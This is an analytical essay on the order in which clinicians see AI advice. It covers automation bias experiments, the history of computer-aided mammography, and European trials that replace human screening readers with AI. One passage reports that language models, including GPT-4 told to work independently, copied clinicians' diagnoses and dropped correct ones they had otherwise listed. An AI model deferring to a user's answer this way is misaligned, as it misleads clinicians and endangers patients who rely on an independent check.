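Someone who uses both sources correctly has b and d equal to 1, and counts only what is new in the AI's evidence. The radiologists gave the AI less weight than their own reading, so b was smaller than d. Suppose a radiologist's own reading puts the odds of disease at 4 to 1, and separate evidence from the AI favours no disease by 9 to 1. The correct odds of disease are 4 to 9, a 31 per cent chance. A radiologist who counts the AI's evidence at half strength treats the 9 to 1 as 3 to 1, gets odds of 4 to 3, and still believes disease is more likely than not.

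The radiologists also treated the AI's opinion as separate evidence from their own reading, even though both came from the same X-ray. Amin and colleagues build this mistake into their model.

Experts in one experiment gave up correct findings because of an AI, while experts in another gave the AI too little weight. The same habit can explain both results. A person who moves part of the way towards every AI answer will be misled when the AI is wrong and won't move far enough when it is right. The tasks also differed. A missing mark on a mammogram affects where people search, whereas the chest readers were given a list of diseases with a probability for each.

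In one of the three designs in the chest X-ray study, radiologists read 50 patients' cases without the AI and then again with it, as in a second-reader workflow. The researchers found no evidence that the order in which radiologists encountered the conditions affected diagnostic quality. But they included this design to deal with memory effects, not to find out which workflow a hospital should use.

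Other experiments in which people saw the AI's output had better results. RSNA (2025), the Radiological Society of North America, announced one in which AI helped radiologists read screening mammograms more accurately and focus more on suspicious areas. Gommers, one of the researchers, told AuntMinnie (*AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*) that the team was running further studies on whether to show the output immediately or only on request. A rule that makes people discount the AI would lose some of these gains.

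### Interfaces that force a first answer

Making people answer before they see advice is one of several "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt quick thinking at the moment of decision. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on 199 people recruited online. Participants saw a picture of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI offered suggestions, some of them wrong. In one design, participants answered first and could change their answer after seeing the suggestion. In the second, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. Two comparison groups saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

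The forcing designs reduced automation bias, which the researchers call overreliance, but did not eliminate it. They most helped participants who enjoy effortful thinking. The main comparison pools the three designs, so it is better evidence for interrupting people in general than for asking them to answer first. Earlier experiments on answering first, also with lay participants, had mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues cite one that found marginal gains and another, partly their own, that found no difference.

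Users gave their lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The veterinary radiologists who judged first were also less keen to use the tool in their daily work, although that difference could be due to chance. A manager who wants to remove such a step to save money can therefore expect little resistance from people who find it a nuisance, and may even present its removal as an improvement to their working day.

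Patients may take the opposite view. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, participants read descriptions of medical consultations and trusted doctors less for using diagnostic AI. The effect disappeared when the doctor looked at the AI's output only after making an assessment. Participants' willingness to follow the doctor's advice changed less, so a clinic might not lose much business by letting doctors see the AI's output first.

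### Two randomised comparisons from 2026

In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university to judge first, see the AI's advice first, or work without AI. They read descriptions of classroom situations and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. A panel of experts had decided which answers were correct, and half of the AI's 12 recommendations were misleading. For example, one situation involved a pupil who rarely spoke up but took notes and finished every task. The misleading advice was that this pupil was disengaged and that the teacher should call on pupils at random.

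When the advice was misleading, trainees who had judged first got both the plan and the reason right 53.5 per cent of the time, compared with 37.3 per cent for those who saw the advice first. They copied the bad recommendation in full about half as often. They did roughly as well as trainees with no AI, so judging first seems to have prevented most of the harm. When the advice was good, the two groups scored 65.2 and 66.2 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant, but Yan did not design the experiment to show that the groups were equivalent.

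A trial with doctors gave a less favourable result. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 American physicians work through written cases for an hour with a specially prompted version of GPT-4. In one group, the AI gave its analysis first. In the other, the doctors first wrote down their diagnoses and next steps, and the AI then compared their answers with its own. Both groups could discuss the case with the AI before finishing.

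Doctors scored 85 per cent when they saw the AI's assessment before giving their own, and 82 per cent when they gave theirs first. The trial was too small to distinguish these scores, as it could reliably detect only gaps of 10 points or more. Both were well above the 75 per cent that doctors had reached before consulting the AI, and the AI alone averaged 87 per cent. The AI-first group did 8.9 per cent better on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that affect treatment, and this difference was significant.

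Judging first also seems to have taken longer. Cases took an average of 688 seconds, compared with 631 when the AI went first, though chance could explain that difference. When the analysis excluded six doctors in the group that judged first who had not followed the procedure on every case, that group's average rose to 723 seconds and the difference became statistically significant. At that rate, a doctor who judges first completes about one-eighth fewer cases in the same time. The researchers decided on this analysis only after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison, but it still makes the veterinary result seem less likely to apply generally.

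The trial also showed that the AI tended to repeat the doctors' answers when it saw them before giving its own, even though it was instructed to analyse the case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when the doctor went first and 3 per cent of the time when the AI went first.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested how seeing a clinician's list of diagnoses affects a language model's own list, using 61 published case records and 21 configurations of eight models. The AI and the clinician had at least three diagnoses in common in 65.8 per cent of runs when the AI had not seen the clinician's list, and in 93.5 per cent when it had. When the clinician's list left out the correct diagnosis, the models became less likely to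 include it, by 5.4 percentage points on average and 29.8 for GPT-4o, though Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. Having the person judge first therefore keeps the two opinions independent only if the software forms its answer without seeing the person's. This is easy to arrange, and mammography software that analyses only the image already does it.

### Weighing the two errors

Judging first protects people from bad advice and makes them waste some good advice. Which effect is larger depends on how often the AI is wrong. If every error counts the same, judging first gives better results when the share of wrong advice is above this level:

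break-even share = loss when the AI is right ÷ (loss when it is right + gain when it is wrong)

Two of the experiments report accuracy separately for right and wrong advice.

| Experiment | Gain from judging first when the AI was wrong | Loss when it was right | Break-even share of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues, for findings on which experts seldom disagree | 4 points | 2 points | 33% |
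| Yan | 16.2 points | 1.0 point | 6% |

The veterinary AI was wrong on about 6 per cent of all findings, far below the break-even share, and the AI-first group did slightly better. In the teaching experiment, half of the advice was wrong, and the trainees who judged first did much better. So which order does better in an experiment depends a good deal on how many errors the researchers include.

The break-even shares are very uncertain. The veterinary differences are small enough to be noise. In the teaching experiment, the uncertainty range for good advice includes a loss of about 12 points, which would raise the break-even share from 6 per cent to over 40.

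In screening, the share of AI advice that is wrong also differs between healthy women and women with cancer. Nearly all the women screened are healthy, and the AI is right about most of them, so judging first might well lower overall accuracy. But the AI in the Danish study missed about 36 per cent of the cancers. That share of wrong advice exceeds both break-even shares in the table, though only just in the veterinary case. If mammography readers behaved like the people in these experiments, which is a large assumption, judging first would find more cancers but also lead to some extra recalls. That could be worthwhile even where the AI-first order gives more correct answers in total, because a missed cancer usually does far more harm than an unnecessary recall.

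An organisation can also avoid part of the trade-off by having someone other than the person who answered first make the final decision. The veterinary radiologists overruled the AI in about 95 per cent of their disagreements with it, and those cases must account for much of the wasted advice. Arbitration makes the first reader's commitment to an answer matter less, but it requires extra readings.

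In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Pesapane advises trainees to read each case before opening the AI's output, calling this the cheapest available protection against anchoring. That seems right for an individual radiologist with time to spare. Whether it is cheap for a department depends on how many seconds the step adds to each case and how many good AI suggestions readers then dismiss. Experiments so far give only rough estimates of both.

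### An hour in a study and a year under a quota

Participants in these experiments worked for at most a few hours per sitting, and no real case depended on their answers. They also saw far more AI errors than people would in ordinary work. A screening reader might go through hundreds of cases without seeing the AI make a serious mistake, and reasonably stop expecting one. Over months, this could make people follow the AI more than they did in the experiments. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) found that radiologists in one hospital system rejected 30 per cent of the AI's positive findings at first, but only 12 per cent by the second year.

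Attitudes may shift even within a single study. Over the first five dog X-rays, the two groups of veterinary radiologists differed by less than 10 percentage points in how often they found the AI useful, but by the last five they differed by as much as 30 points. Forty images are too few to tell whether the people who judged first would eventually have stopped opening the AI's output, or whether the others would have stopped looking properly at the images.

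*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments that put lay participants under time pressure. Together, they suggest that hurried people stick with whichever answer came first. When participants saw the AI's prediction first, those with less time were less likely to move far enough away from a wrong one. When they gave their own answer first, those with less time were less likely to accept the AI's prediction. In a third experiment, showing the AI's advice first made hurried people faster, with about the same accuracy. A manager who measured only speed and average accuracy would therefore choose to show the advice first.

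Experts may react similarly. Time pressure did not make the pathologists in Aubreville's experiment give in to wrong advice more often, but their estimates moved further towards the AI's, and their performance suffered more when they relied on it. Still, a time limit in a single session is a poor substitute for studying a real quota, because it doesn't tire people out over months of understaffed shifts and nobody's pay or job depends on it.

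The biggest gap in these experiments is that they don't show whether people under a quota would take the first answer seriously. Participants in every comparison of the two orders had reason to, because the researchers had recruited them to give it. Readers with a quota may record one only to unlock the AI's output. There are small signs of this even under supervision. The six doctors who departed from the procedure in Everett and colleagues' trial were clearly faster than the rest of their group, since the average time rose when the researchers left them out. Yan excluded ten trainees for finishing the main task in under eight minutes, but a department with a quota could not exclude its hurried readers. Including everyone in Yan's two AI groups weakened the benefit of judging first only slightly, though the hurried trainees were few and had nothing to gain by rushing.

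## How computer-aided mammography moved from second reading to concurrent reading

American mammography provides a much longer test than any experiment. In 1998 the FDA approved software for radiologists to consult after reading the images themselves. Nearly every American clinic with digital mammography had acquired such software by 2017, when the FDA approved a product whose output radiologists could see from the start. There is much better evidence of what clinics bought and what regulators allowed than of how radiologists used the software.

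### Software for a second look

Computer-aided detection (CAD) marks areas of a medical image that might be cancer. The first such product for mammography was the ImageChecker M1000. According to the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record of June 1998, its purpose was to point out, after the radiologist's initial reading, areas the radiologist might have overlooked. The FDA approved a rival product, MammoReader, for the same use in January 2002. If radiologists finish their own reading first and never drop a finding because the software has not marked it, CAD can add findings but cannot make them miss a cancer they would otherwise have caught. The drawbacks are more false alarms and a second pass over the images.

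Clinics were slow to adopt CAD until insurers paid more for it. In 2001 radiologists used it on fewer than 5 per cent of American screening mammograms. Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people, raised its payment in 2002, and use in screening rose from 39 per cent in 2004 to 74 per cent in 2008, according to Health Imaging. Medicare eventually paid about $7 per examination, and many private insurers paid more than $20. *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* (Masud, Al-Rei and Lokker, 2019) suggests that these payments may explain why CAD spread so fast.

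They also cite a rise from 5 per cent in 2003 to 83 per cent in 2012 in the share of all screening mammograms that were both digital and read with CAD. Part of that rise therefore came from clinics replacing film. Among practices that already had digital mammography, telephone surveys found that 91.4 per cent used CAD in 2008 and 92.3 per cent in 2016.

Double reading is uncommon in the United States, and *Radiologists perceptions of computer aided detection versus double reading for mammography* gives as one possible reason the fact that insurers did not pay for a second radiologist. In its survey of 257 radiologists, 74 per cent thought that a second reader improved cancer detection, and 55 per cent thought that computer-aided detection (CAD) did. Yet 72 per cent did not use double reading for screening, while more than three-quarters used CAD at least sometimes. The break-even condition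 predicts this pattern, since clinics earned a fee for using CAD but not for a second reading.

At least one practice, Charlotte Radiology, had two people read every screening mammogram until 2003, then replaced the second reader with CAD, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Breast screening trial favors computer aided detection*. The second radiologist had made a substantial difference, raising sensitivity from 81.4 to 88 per cent and the recall rate from 10.2 to 11.9 per cent.

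### No clear gain in accuracy

Two large studies of ordinary practice did not bear out laboratory tests suggesting that CAD would find many overlooked cancers. Joshua Fenton's team followed 43 facilities in three states from 1998 to 2002, during which seven of them introduced CAD (summarised in AuntMinnie, 2008). Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it between 2003 and 2009. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* (Branch, Williams and colleagues, 2022) cites the Lehman study among several with similar results.

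| | Fenton: seven facilities before CAD | Fenton: the same facilities after | Lehman: without CAD | Lehman: with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Recall rate | 10.1% | 13.2% | 9.1% | 8.7% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 examinations | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

At the seven facilities using CAD in Fenton's study, recalls rose by almost a third and biopsies by a fifth. Only 156 of the women screened with CAD had cancer, too few to rule out a useful gain in sensitivity. But according to NEJM Clinician, a later analysis of 1.6 million mammograms from 90 centres found that sensitivity did not change and recalls rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

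False marks were a large part of the problem. Lehman and colleagues calculate that even on the most optimistic estimate, CAD would find one extra cancer in every 1,000 women while putting 2,000 to 4,000 false marks on their mammograms. Radiologists may also read too much into a mark, which on its own is weak evidence of a rare disease. Branch and colleagues told 28 radiologists how common cancer was, how often a hypothetical program erred and what result it gave for a mammogram they could not see. Each radiologist answered 20 such questions, and on average they overestimated the chance of cancer by 30 percentage points.

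In the study by Lehman and colleagues, the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD caught 89.6 per cent of cancers without it and 83.3 per cent with it. This should not happen if radiologists first read the images independently and keep what they find. If the fall is real, some of them probably searched less carefully because they knew the marks were coming, looked at the marks early, or dropped suspicions about areas the software had not marked. However, the result comes from a subgroup, and clinics may have used CAD more often on difficult cases. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about it.

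### Did radiologists read first?

There is little evidence on how often radiologists in routine work finished their own reading before opening the CAD marks, and no published log seems to show it. Masud and colleagues searched for articles from 2010 to early 2018 on how clinics had taken up CAD, found nine, and concluded that researchers had not reported the details of how clinics implemented it. They write that radiologists generally look at the marks after making their own interpretation, but give no figure for how often. The telephone surveys recorded whether practices used CAD, and the survey of 257 radiologists covered how much they used it and what they thought of it. Fenton's team found out when each facility started using CAD and for what share of its mammograms, but not what happened on individual cases.

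Observations and tests of radiologists give some idea of what a genuine second look involved. Masud and colleagues describe a study in which five radiologists interpreted 267 cases. Reviewing the computer's marks added an average of 23 seconds a case, or 19 per cent, and changed the radiologist's conclusion in five cases. That is about 20 minutes for each changed conclusion, and some of the changes may have been for the worse. AuntMinnie's *CAD with digital mammo doesn't improve radiologist performance* reports that radiologists in another reader study also rarely changed their decisions after seeing the marks.

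A radiologist who finds that the second pass almost never matters has an obvious reason to merge it with the first, even if the label requires separate passes. The adoption figures therefore show only that clinics kept buying a product whose approved use required independent judgment, not that radiologists kept exercising it until 2017.

### From four images to hundreds

An ordinary digital mammogram usually consists of four images. Tomosynthesis, or 3D mammography, can produce hundreds because it shows the breast in thin slices (Imaging Technology News, 2017). Radiologists take almost twice as long to read a tomosynthesis exam. Nair and colleagues thought that having to read each scan twice had put lung radiologists off second-reader software. The same objection is stronger in breast screening with tomosynthesis, because each reading takes almost twice as long.

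In March 2017 the FDA approved PowerLook Tomo Detection, made by the American company iCAD. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2017) describes it as software for radiologists to use concurrently while reading 3D examinations from one model of GE scanner. The product was a response to radiologists' complaints about how long 3D examinations took, according to Citeline's *iCAD Touts PMA-Approved Tool As Time-Saver For 3D Breast Assessment*. According to AuntMinnie's *FDA OK's iCAD tomosynthesis software*, it finds suspicious areas in the slices and blends them into a single 2D overview. A radiologist who begins with the overview therefore sees the software's selections before forming their own judgment.

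In the product's reader study, 20 radiologists read 240 cases with and without the software. *Concurrent Computer-Aided Detection Improves Reading Time of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (2018), a summary from the American Journal of Roentgenology, reports that reading time fell by 29.2 per cent and that the radiologists performed as well with the software as without it. The summary lists no funder. The lead researcher, Richard Benedikt, worked for Intrinsic Imaging, which also carried out the main study of the product's next version.

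iCAD paid for that second study, and several of its authors were iCAD employees or consultants. Conant, Toledano and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Accuracy and Efficiency with Concurrent Use of Artificial Intelligence*, had 24 radiologists read 260 examinations, 65 of which showed cancer. Each radiologist read every case twice, once with the software and once without, at least four weeks apart. With the software, average reading time fell from 64 to 30 seconds, sensitivity rose from 77 to 85 per cent and specificity rose from 63 to 70 per cent. All but one of the radiologists got faster.

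These gains are large, and the company's funding does not make them false. But a radiologist who searched every slice as thoroughly as before and also checked the software's outlines would be unlikely to finish in half the time. The readers must have searched less or decided sooner. That does no harm when the software has found the cancer, but readers who search less may overlook the cancers it misses. In this study the software missed only six of the 65 cancers, too few to show whether readers were missing them too. Conant and colleagues also acknowledge that radiologists may behave differently in a reader study than in a clinic. Their readers had no earlier images or patient histories, and a quarter of the cases were cancers.

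Both iCAD studies compared concurrent reading with unaided reading, so neither tested whether radiologists would have found more by judging first and then looking at the software's output. Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2015), in *Assessment of the Incremental Benefit of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)*, report such a comparison for CT scans of the colon, which also contain hundreds of slices. Sixteen experienced radiologists correctly identified 57.5 per cent of the patients with polyps when they worked alone, 62.1 per cent when the marks were on display from the start, and 64.4 per cent when they judged before seeing the marks. The difference between the two orders was wider for individual polyps of at least 6 millimetres. Compared with working alone, readers found 3.0 percentage points more of these in concurrent reading and 9.1 points more in second reading. In another experiment, however,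 seven people who searched ordinary mammograms for simulated masses did about equally well in either order. Second reading may find somewhat more, but these experiments do not establish that it does.

AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts* describes another option, an interactive system that shows its assessment of an area only when the radiologist asks for it. The radiologist has to search the whole image unaided, and the software helps only with interpretation. When nine readers tried such a system on 120 mammograms, they found more cancers than they did alone and took about a second longer per case. A clinic can therefore keep the independent search with almost no extra reading time, but it gives up help with overlooked areas and the time that concurrent reading would save.

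American regulation now allows both second and concurrent reading. In February 2020 the FDA moved the ImageChecker and MammoReader into its middle risk class. Innolitics' *M1000 IMAGECHECKER (P970058)* quotes the definition of the device type, which covers software that marks or highlights parts of an image or directs clinicians' attention "in any other manner". The definition does not specify whether clinicians should read the image before seeing the software's marks. The FDA's 2022 guidance for makers still describes second reading as a way to test a product. The approved reading order therefore depends on the product a clinic buys. These documents do not show how many radiologists now read concurrently.

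### Britain kept its second reader

The British trial CADET II, led by Fiona Gilbert, tested whether CAD could replace the second reader, with largely favourable results. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports that the trial included 31,057 women at three English centres, nearly all of whom had their mammograms read both ways. Two readers found 199 of 227 cancers, and one reader with CAD found 198. The recall rate was 3.4 per cent with two readers and 3.9 per cent with one reader and CAD.

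The two methods found almost the same number of cancers, but not all the same ones. If the 227 cancers are those that at least one method found, as the published detection rates imply, then both methods found 170 of them. Two readers found another 29 that the single reader with CAD missed, and the single reader with CAD found 28 that the two readers missed. Changing the method would therefore have changed which women benefited.

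English screening did not replace the second reader with computer-aided detection (CAD), and every woman in Cooper and colleagues' study still had two readers several years later. Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012) note in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* that European guidelines called for two independent readers, but the programme also had a financial reason to keep them. An economic analysis summarised by Masud and colleagues found that, in large screening units, one reader with CAD would cost £227 more per 1,000 women than two readers. In small units, it would cost £590 more. Equipment, training and follow-up tests for the additional women recalled would have cost more than the reading time saved.

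American clinics and the British programme were considering similar CAD software, but the clinics collected a fee each time they used it, while the British programme had to pay for the machines and the extra recalls out of its own budget. In Britain, pressure to save money therefore favoured keeping the second human reader. This depended on the price and accuracy of CAD at the time, so cheaper software with fewer false alarms could reverse it.

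### Cost, algorithms or image sets

The cost of radiologists' time is the simplest explanation for the move to concurrent reading. Reviewing the software's marks afterwards added 19 per cent to reading time, while displaying them from the start cut it by 29 to 53 per cent. But the second pass had taken extra time since 1998, so this does not explain the timing of the change. Insurers' fees may have delayed it. At $7 for 23 seconds of extra work, reviewing marks brought in about $1,100 an hour before deducting the cost of the software. While insurers paid that fee, a clinic had little financial reason to object to the second pass, even if its radiologists found it tedious.

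Better algorithms might explain the timing of the change, but they are not in themselves a reason to change the reading order, because they make a second look more worthwhile too. Conant and colleagues suggest that their software's accuracy and confidence scores contributed to their results, along with the concurrent display. Radiologists are also more likely to tolerate marks from the outset if fewer of them are false. But the first version of iCAD's product made radiologists faster without making them worse, and it did not need to make them more accurate to win approval.

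The growing size of image sets is the explanation that best fits the timing of the move to concurrent reading. Researchers had been testing concurrent reading on lung and colon scans before iCAD's approval, and it arrived in mammography with the 3D examination. All of these involve scrolling through many slices, which makes a second pass slow and therefore expensive. This explanation still rests on cost, but it accounts for when the cost became a problem. The evidence is circumstantial, since nobody seems to have compared clinics that adopted 3D imaging with similar clinics that did not.

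Radiologists now also see the software's opinion first on some ordinary mammograms, as with the "normal" tags in the German study, so image size cannot fully explain the move to concurrent reading. Large image sets may have first made concurrent reading attractive, but clinics evidently value the time savings even when the reading is short.

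## Trials that remove one or both human readers from breast screening

American clinics that adopted CAD still had a radiologist read every mammogram. Since 2021, European researchers have been testing arrangements that save much more labour by replacing one of the two human readers with AI or, for most women, replacing both. The trials run in working screening programmes, so they can show whether programmes find fewer cancers when people make fewer judgments.

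Two Swedish trials tested different ways of using AI. ScreenTrustCAD compared two radiologists with one radiologist plus AI, and MASAI used AI scores to decide whether one or two radiologists would read each examination. In Córdoba, Spain, researchers tested letting software close low-risk cases by itself. The British trial EDITH, which began recruiting in November 2026, is testing two arrangements against ordinary double reading.

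| Trial | People who judge each image | What they see first | Main outcomes | Human readings saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustCAD | Two during the trial; one if a programme adopted the arrangement | The image alone | Cancers detected | None during the trial; one per woman on adoption |
| MASAI | One for AI scores of 1 to 9, two for a score of 10 | The AI's score with the image; marks follow for scores of 8 to 10 | Interval cancers | 44% |
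| Córdoba | None for low-risk images, two for the rest | The image, with AI support | Cancers detected, recalls and workload | 64% |
| EDITH, AI after the reader | One | The image alone | Cancers detected and recalls | Not yet known |
| EDITH, AI before the reader | One if the AI rates cancer unlikely, two if likely | The AI's decision | Cancers detected and recalls | Not yet known |

The table leaves out arbitration and consensus meetings.

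### One radiologist and an AI

ScreenTrustCAD did the most to protect independent judgment. Two radiologists and an AI system each assessed the mammograms of 55,581 women, and neither radiologist saw the other's assessment or the AI's. If any of the three flagged an examination, it went to a consensus discussion. According to Sossavi and colleagues, the AI flagged an examination when its score reached a threshold that the researchers had set beforehand using other data.

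Karin Dembrower's team had recorded the results from both radiologists and the AI, so it could work out which cancers each combination of readers would have brought to the discussion. AuntMinnie reported that one radiologist plus AI did as well as two radiologists and produced fewer false positives overall. The AI alone also did as well as two radiologists, but it only chose which cases people would discuss. Fredrik Strand, the senior author, said it was now safe to say that AI could assist and replace radiologists' readings in screening.

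However, two radiologists still read every woman's images in this trial, and the programme still found the cancers that only the second one had flagged. Radiologists may also read differently when they know that a colleague, rather than only software, will read the same images. The trial is good evidence that this AI could pick out cancers about as well as a second radiologist, but much weaker evidence about how carefully the first would read without the second.

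### What MASAI's readers saw, and when

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial removed human readers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women in south-west Sweden to AI-supported screening or to double reading without AI. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in their safety analysis of the first 80,000 women, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*.

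A program called Transpara gave each examination in the AI group a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The score appeared on the worklist and beside the images, so readers knew it from the start. They first looked at the images without the program's marks, then looked again with the marks displayed if the score was 8 or above.

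Readers therefore saw the software's marks after first looking at the images, as in a second-reader design, but they knew its score while they looked, as in concurrent reading. The published procedure has no step in which they record a verdict before seeing the marks. On a strict definition, no reader in the AI group made an independent judgment, except on the roughly 0.8 per cent of examinations that the software failed to score.

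In MASAI's comparison group, two people read each image, but the second reader could see the first reader's verdict, as is normal in that region. The trial therefore compared roughly one independent human judgment per image with none. It did not test what a programme loses by giving up two readers who judge separately.

### What MASAI found

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the detection and workload figures for the whole trial in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Gommers and colleagues reported the interval cancers after two years of follow-up.

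| | AI-supported screening | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Human readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings, even counting those at consensus meetings. Lång and colleagues did not measure the time saved, but they estimated that one radiologist reading 50 examinations an hour would have needed 4.6 months less for the AI group in their safety analysis than for the comparison group.

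The main test was whether AI-supported screening led to more interval cancers. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20 per cent. The rate was 12 per cent lower in the AI group, with an uncertainty range from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher, so the result was only just within the accepted limit. Based on the figures in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the difference could be anywhere from 70 fewer interval cancers per 100,000 women to 28 more. The cancer news site ecancer reported that AI-supported mammography reduces later diagnoses by 12 per cent, but the trial did not establish any reduction.

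The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because the calculation counts only cancers found at screening or as interval cancers. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (about 82, compared with 93 in the other group). If all the extra cancers would otherwise have come to light within two years, the AI group should have had close to 76 fewer interval cancers.

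Most of the extra cancers would probably otherwise have been found at the next screening, after it, or never. Finding a dangerous cancer one round earlier is a benefit, but finding one that would never have caused trouble is overdiagnosis, which exposes a woman to treatment she doesn't need. Hernström and colleagues found that most of the additional invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes, which gives some grounds for optimism. The number of in situ cancers detected rose from 45 to 68. These cancers have not spread into surrounding tissue and are the most likely to be overdiagnosed, but about half of the additional ones were high-grade.

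Even with these qualifications, MASAI is strong evidence that a programme can remove a large share of its human reading, and show the remaining readers the AI's score from the start, without harming women. The trial was randomised and took place in an ordinary screening programme, and only 0.2 per cent of the women who came for screening in the safety analysis opted out. Unlike most research on AI in screening, it also counted the cancers that everyone had missed. In terms of the break-even condition, the harm averted by keeping the old arrangement was too small to detect and may have been negative.

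### Several changes at once

The trial cannot show which of its changes produced the benefit. Compared with double reading, AI-supported screening changed the number of readers, showed them the AI's risk scores and marks, and instructed them to recall women in the top 1 per cent of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. A highly accurate AI might have produced the whole gain by choosing which cases got a second reader. Alternatively, the marks might have drawn attention to tumours that readers would have overlooked, or the high scores might have made readers more willing to act on faint signs.

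Lång and colleagues wanted the score to influence readers. Their rationale was "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected readers to raise fewer false alarms when they knew an examination was low-risk, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high-risk. In their analysis, radiologists recalled 1.2 per cent of the women with scores of 1 to 9 and 14.5 per cent of those with a score of 10. Cancer was far more common in the second group, so there would have been a large gap even if the score had been hidden. A trial that sorted examinations by score but hid the score from some readers could measure how much displaying it added to the gap.

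Radiologists overruled the AI in about three-fifths of the examinations in the top risk group, recalling only 189 of 490 despite the instruction. Of the women recalled, 136 had cancer. The NHS screening readers in the eye-tracking experiment likewise coped better with false marks than with missing ones.

The safety analysis is less reassuring about what readers do when the AI finds nothing. Lång and colleagues concluded that the scores and marks did not seem to cause harmful automation bias, because the share of false positives stayed the same. But a reader who looks less carefully because an examination got a low score of 2 would recall fewer healthy women and miss more cancers. To detect that, researchers would need to compare readers who could see the low scores with readers who could not, and then follow the women for interval cancers. Interval cancers were later found not to have clearly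 risen overall, which makes a large effect unlikely, but better detection elsewhere could have offset a small one.

Human readers also had information that the software did not. About a quarter of the recalls among women with scores of 1 to 9 were for symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump. These recalls relied on the kind of separate evidence that makes a second judge worth having, although Lång and colleagues do not say how many led to a cancer diagnosis.

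### Twenty months, half of them without AI

MASAI recruited for about 20 months. Lång and colleagues warn that if AI proves safe, automation bias could grow over time as readers come to rely on it too much. In the study by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, radiologists rejected the AI's findings much less often by the second year, so 20 months may be too short to show how much readers will eventually rely on AI. A radiologist interviewed by Diagnostic Imaging (2026) also pointed out that nobody yet knows whether the results will hold in later screening rounds.

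The trial's design probably slowed any such change. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a six-sided die to decide whether to read for the AI group or the comparison group. The same 16 people therefore spent about half their sessions reading without AI, which kept them in practice. A programme that used AI for all its screening would lose those sessions. All but one of MASAI's readers also had more than two years' experience in breast imaging, and that one was not allowed to read alone. Radiologists who train with the AI's scores always on display may never develop the same ability to disagree with them.

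MASAI is also less relevant to American clinics than to European programmes. One of the interviewed radiologists noted that American practices normally have a single reader. They could therefore use the same software to save labour only by speeding up that reader or leaving some images unread.

### Images that nobody reads

MASAI's figures can be used to argue for removing the remaining reader from low-scoring examinations. In the safety analysis, 30,464 examinations scored between 1 and 7. They took up about two-thirds of the human readings in the AI group, and readers found six of the group's 244 cancers in them. At 50 examinations an hour, a radiologist would spend roughly 100 hours on these examinations for each cancer found. A manager who has already accepted the argument for removing the second reader will find it hard to defend keeping the first for this work.

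The six cancers may understate how many an independent reader could find, because MASAI's readers knew that the AI had given these women low scores. A Norwegian study suggests that the understatement is not large. Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, describes how researchers ran an AI system on 30,724 past 3D examinations. Triage could have cut human reading by about 70 per cent while missing 2.7 per cent of the cancers that screening had found. The scores cannot have discouraged the original readers, because the researchers added them afterwards. MASAI's six cancers were a similar share of its total, at 2.5 per cent, though the two studies used different scans and cut-offs.

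The Córdoba trial tested this further step prospectively. Esperanza Elías-Cabot and her colleagues studied 31,301 women who had mammograms between 2022 and 2024, as Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. Under the AI strategy, Transpara classed nearly two-thirds of the examinations as low-risk, and these counted as normal without a human reading them. Two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The trial compared this strategy with standard double reading in which neither radiologist saw the other's verdict.

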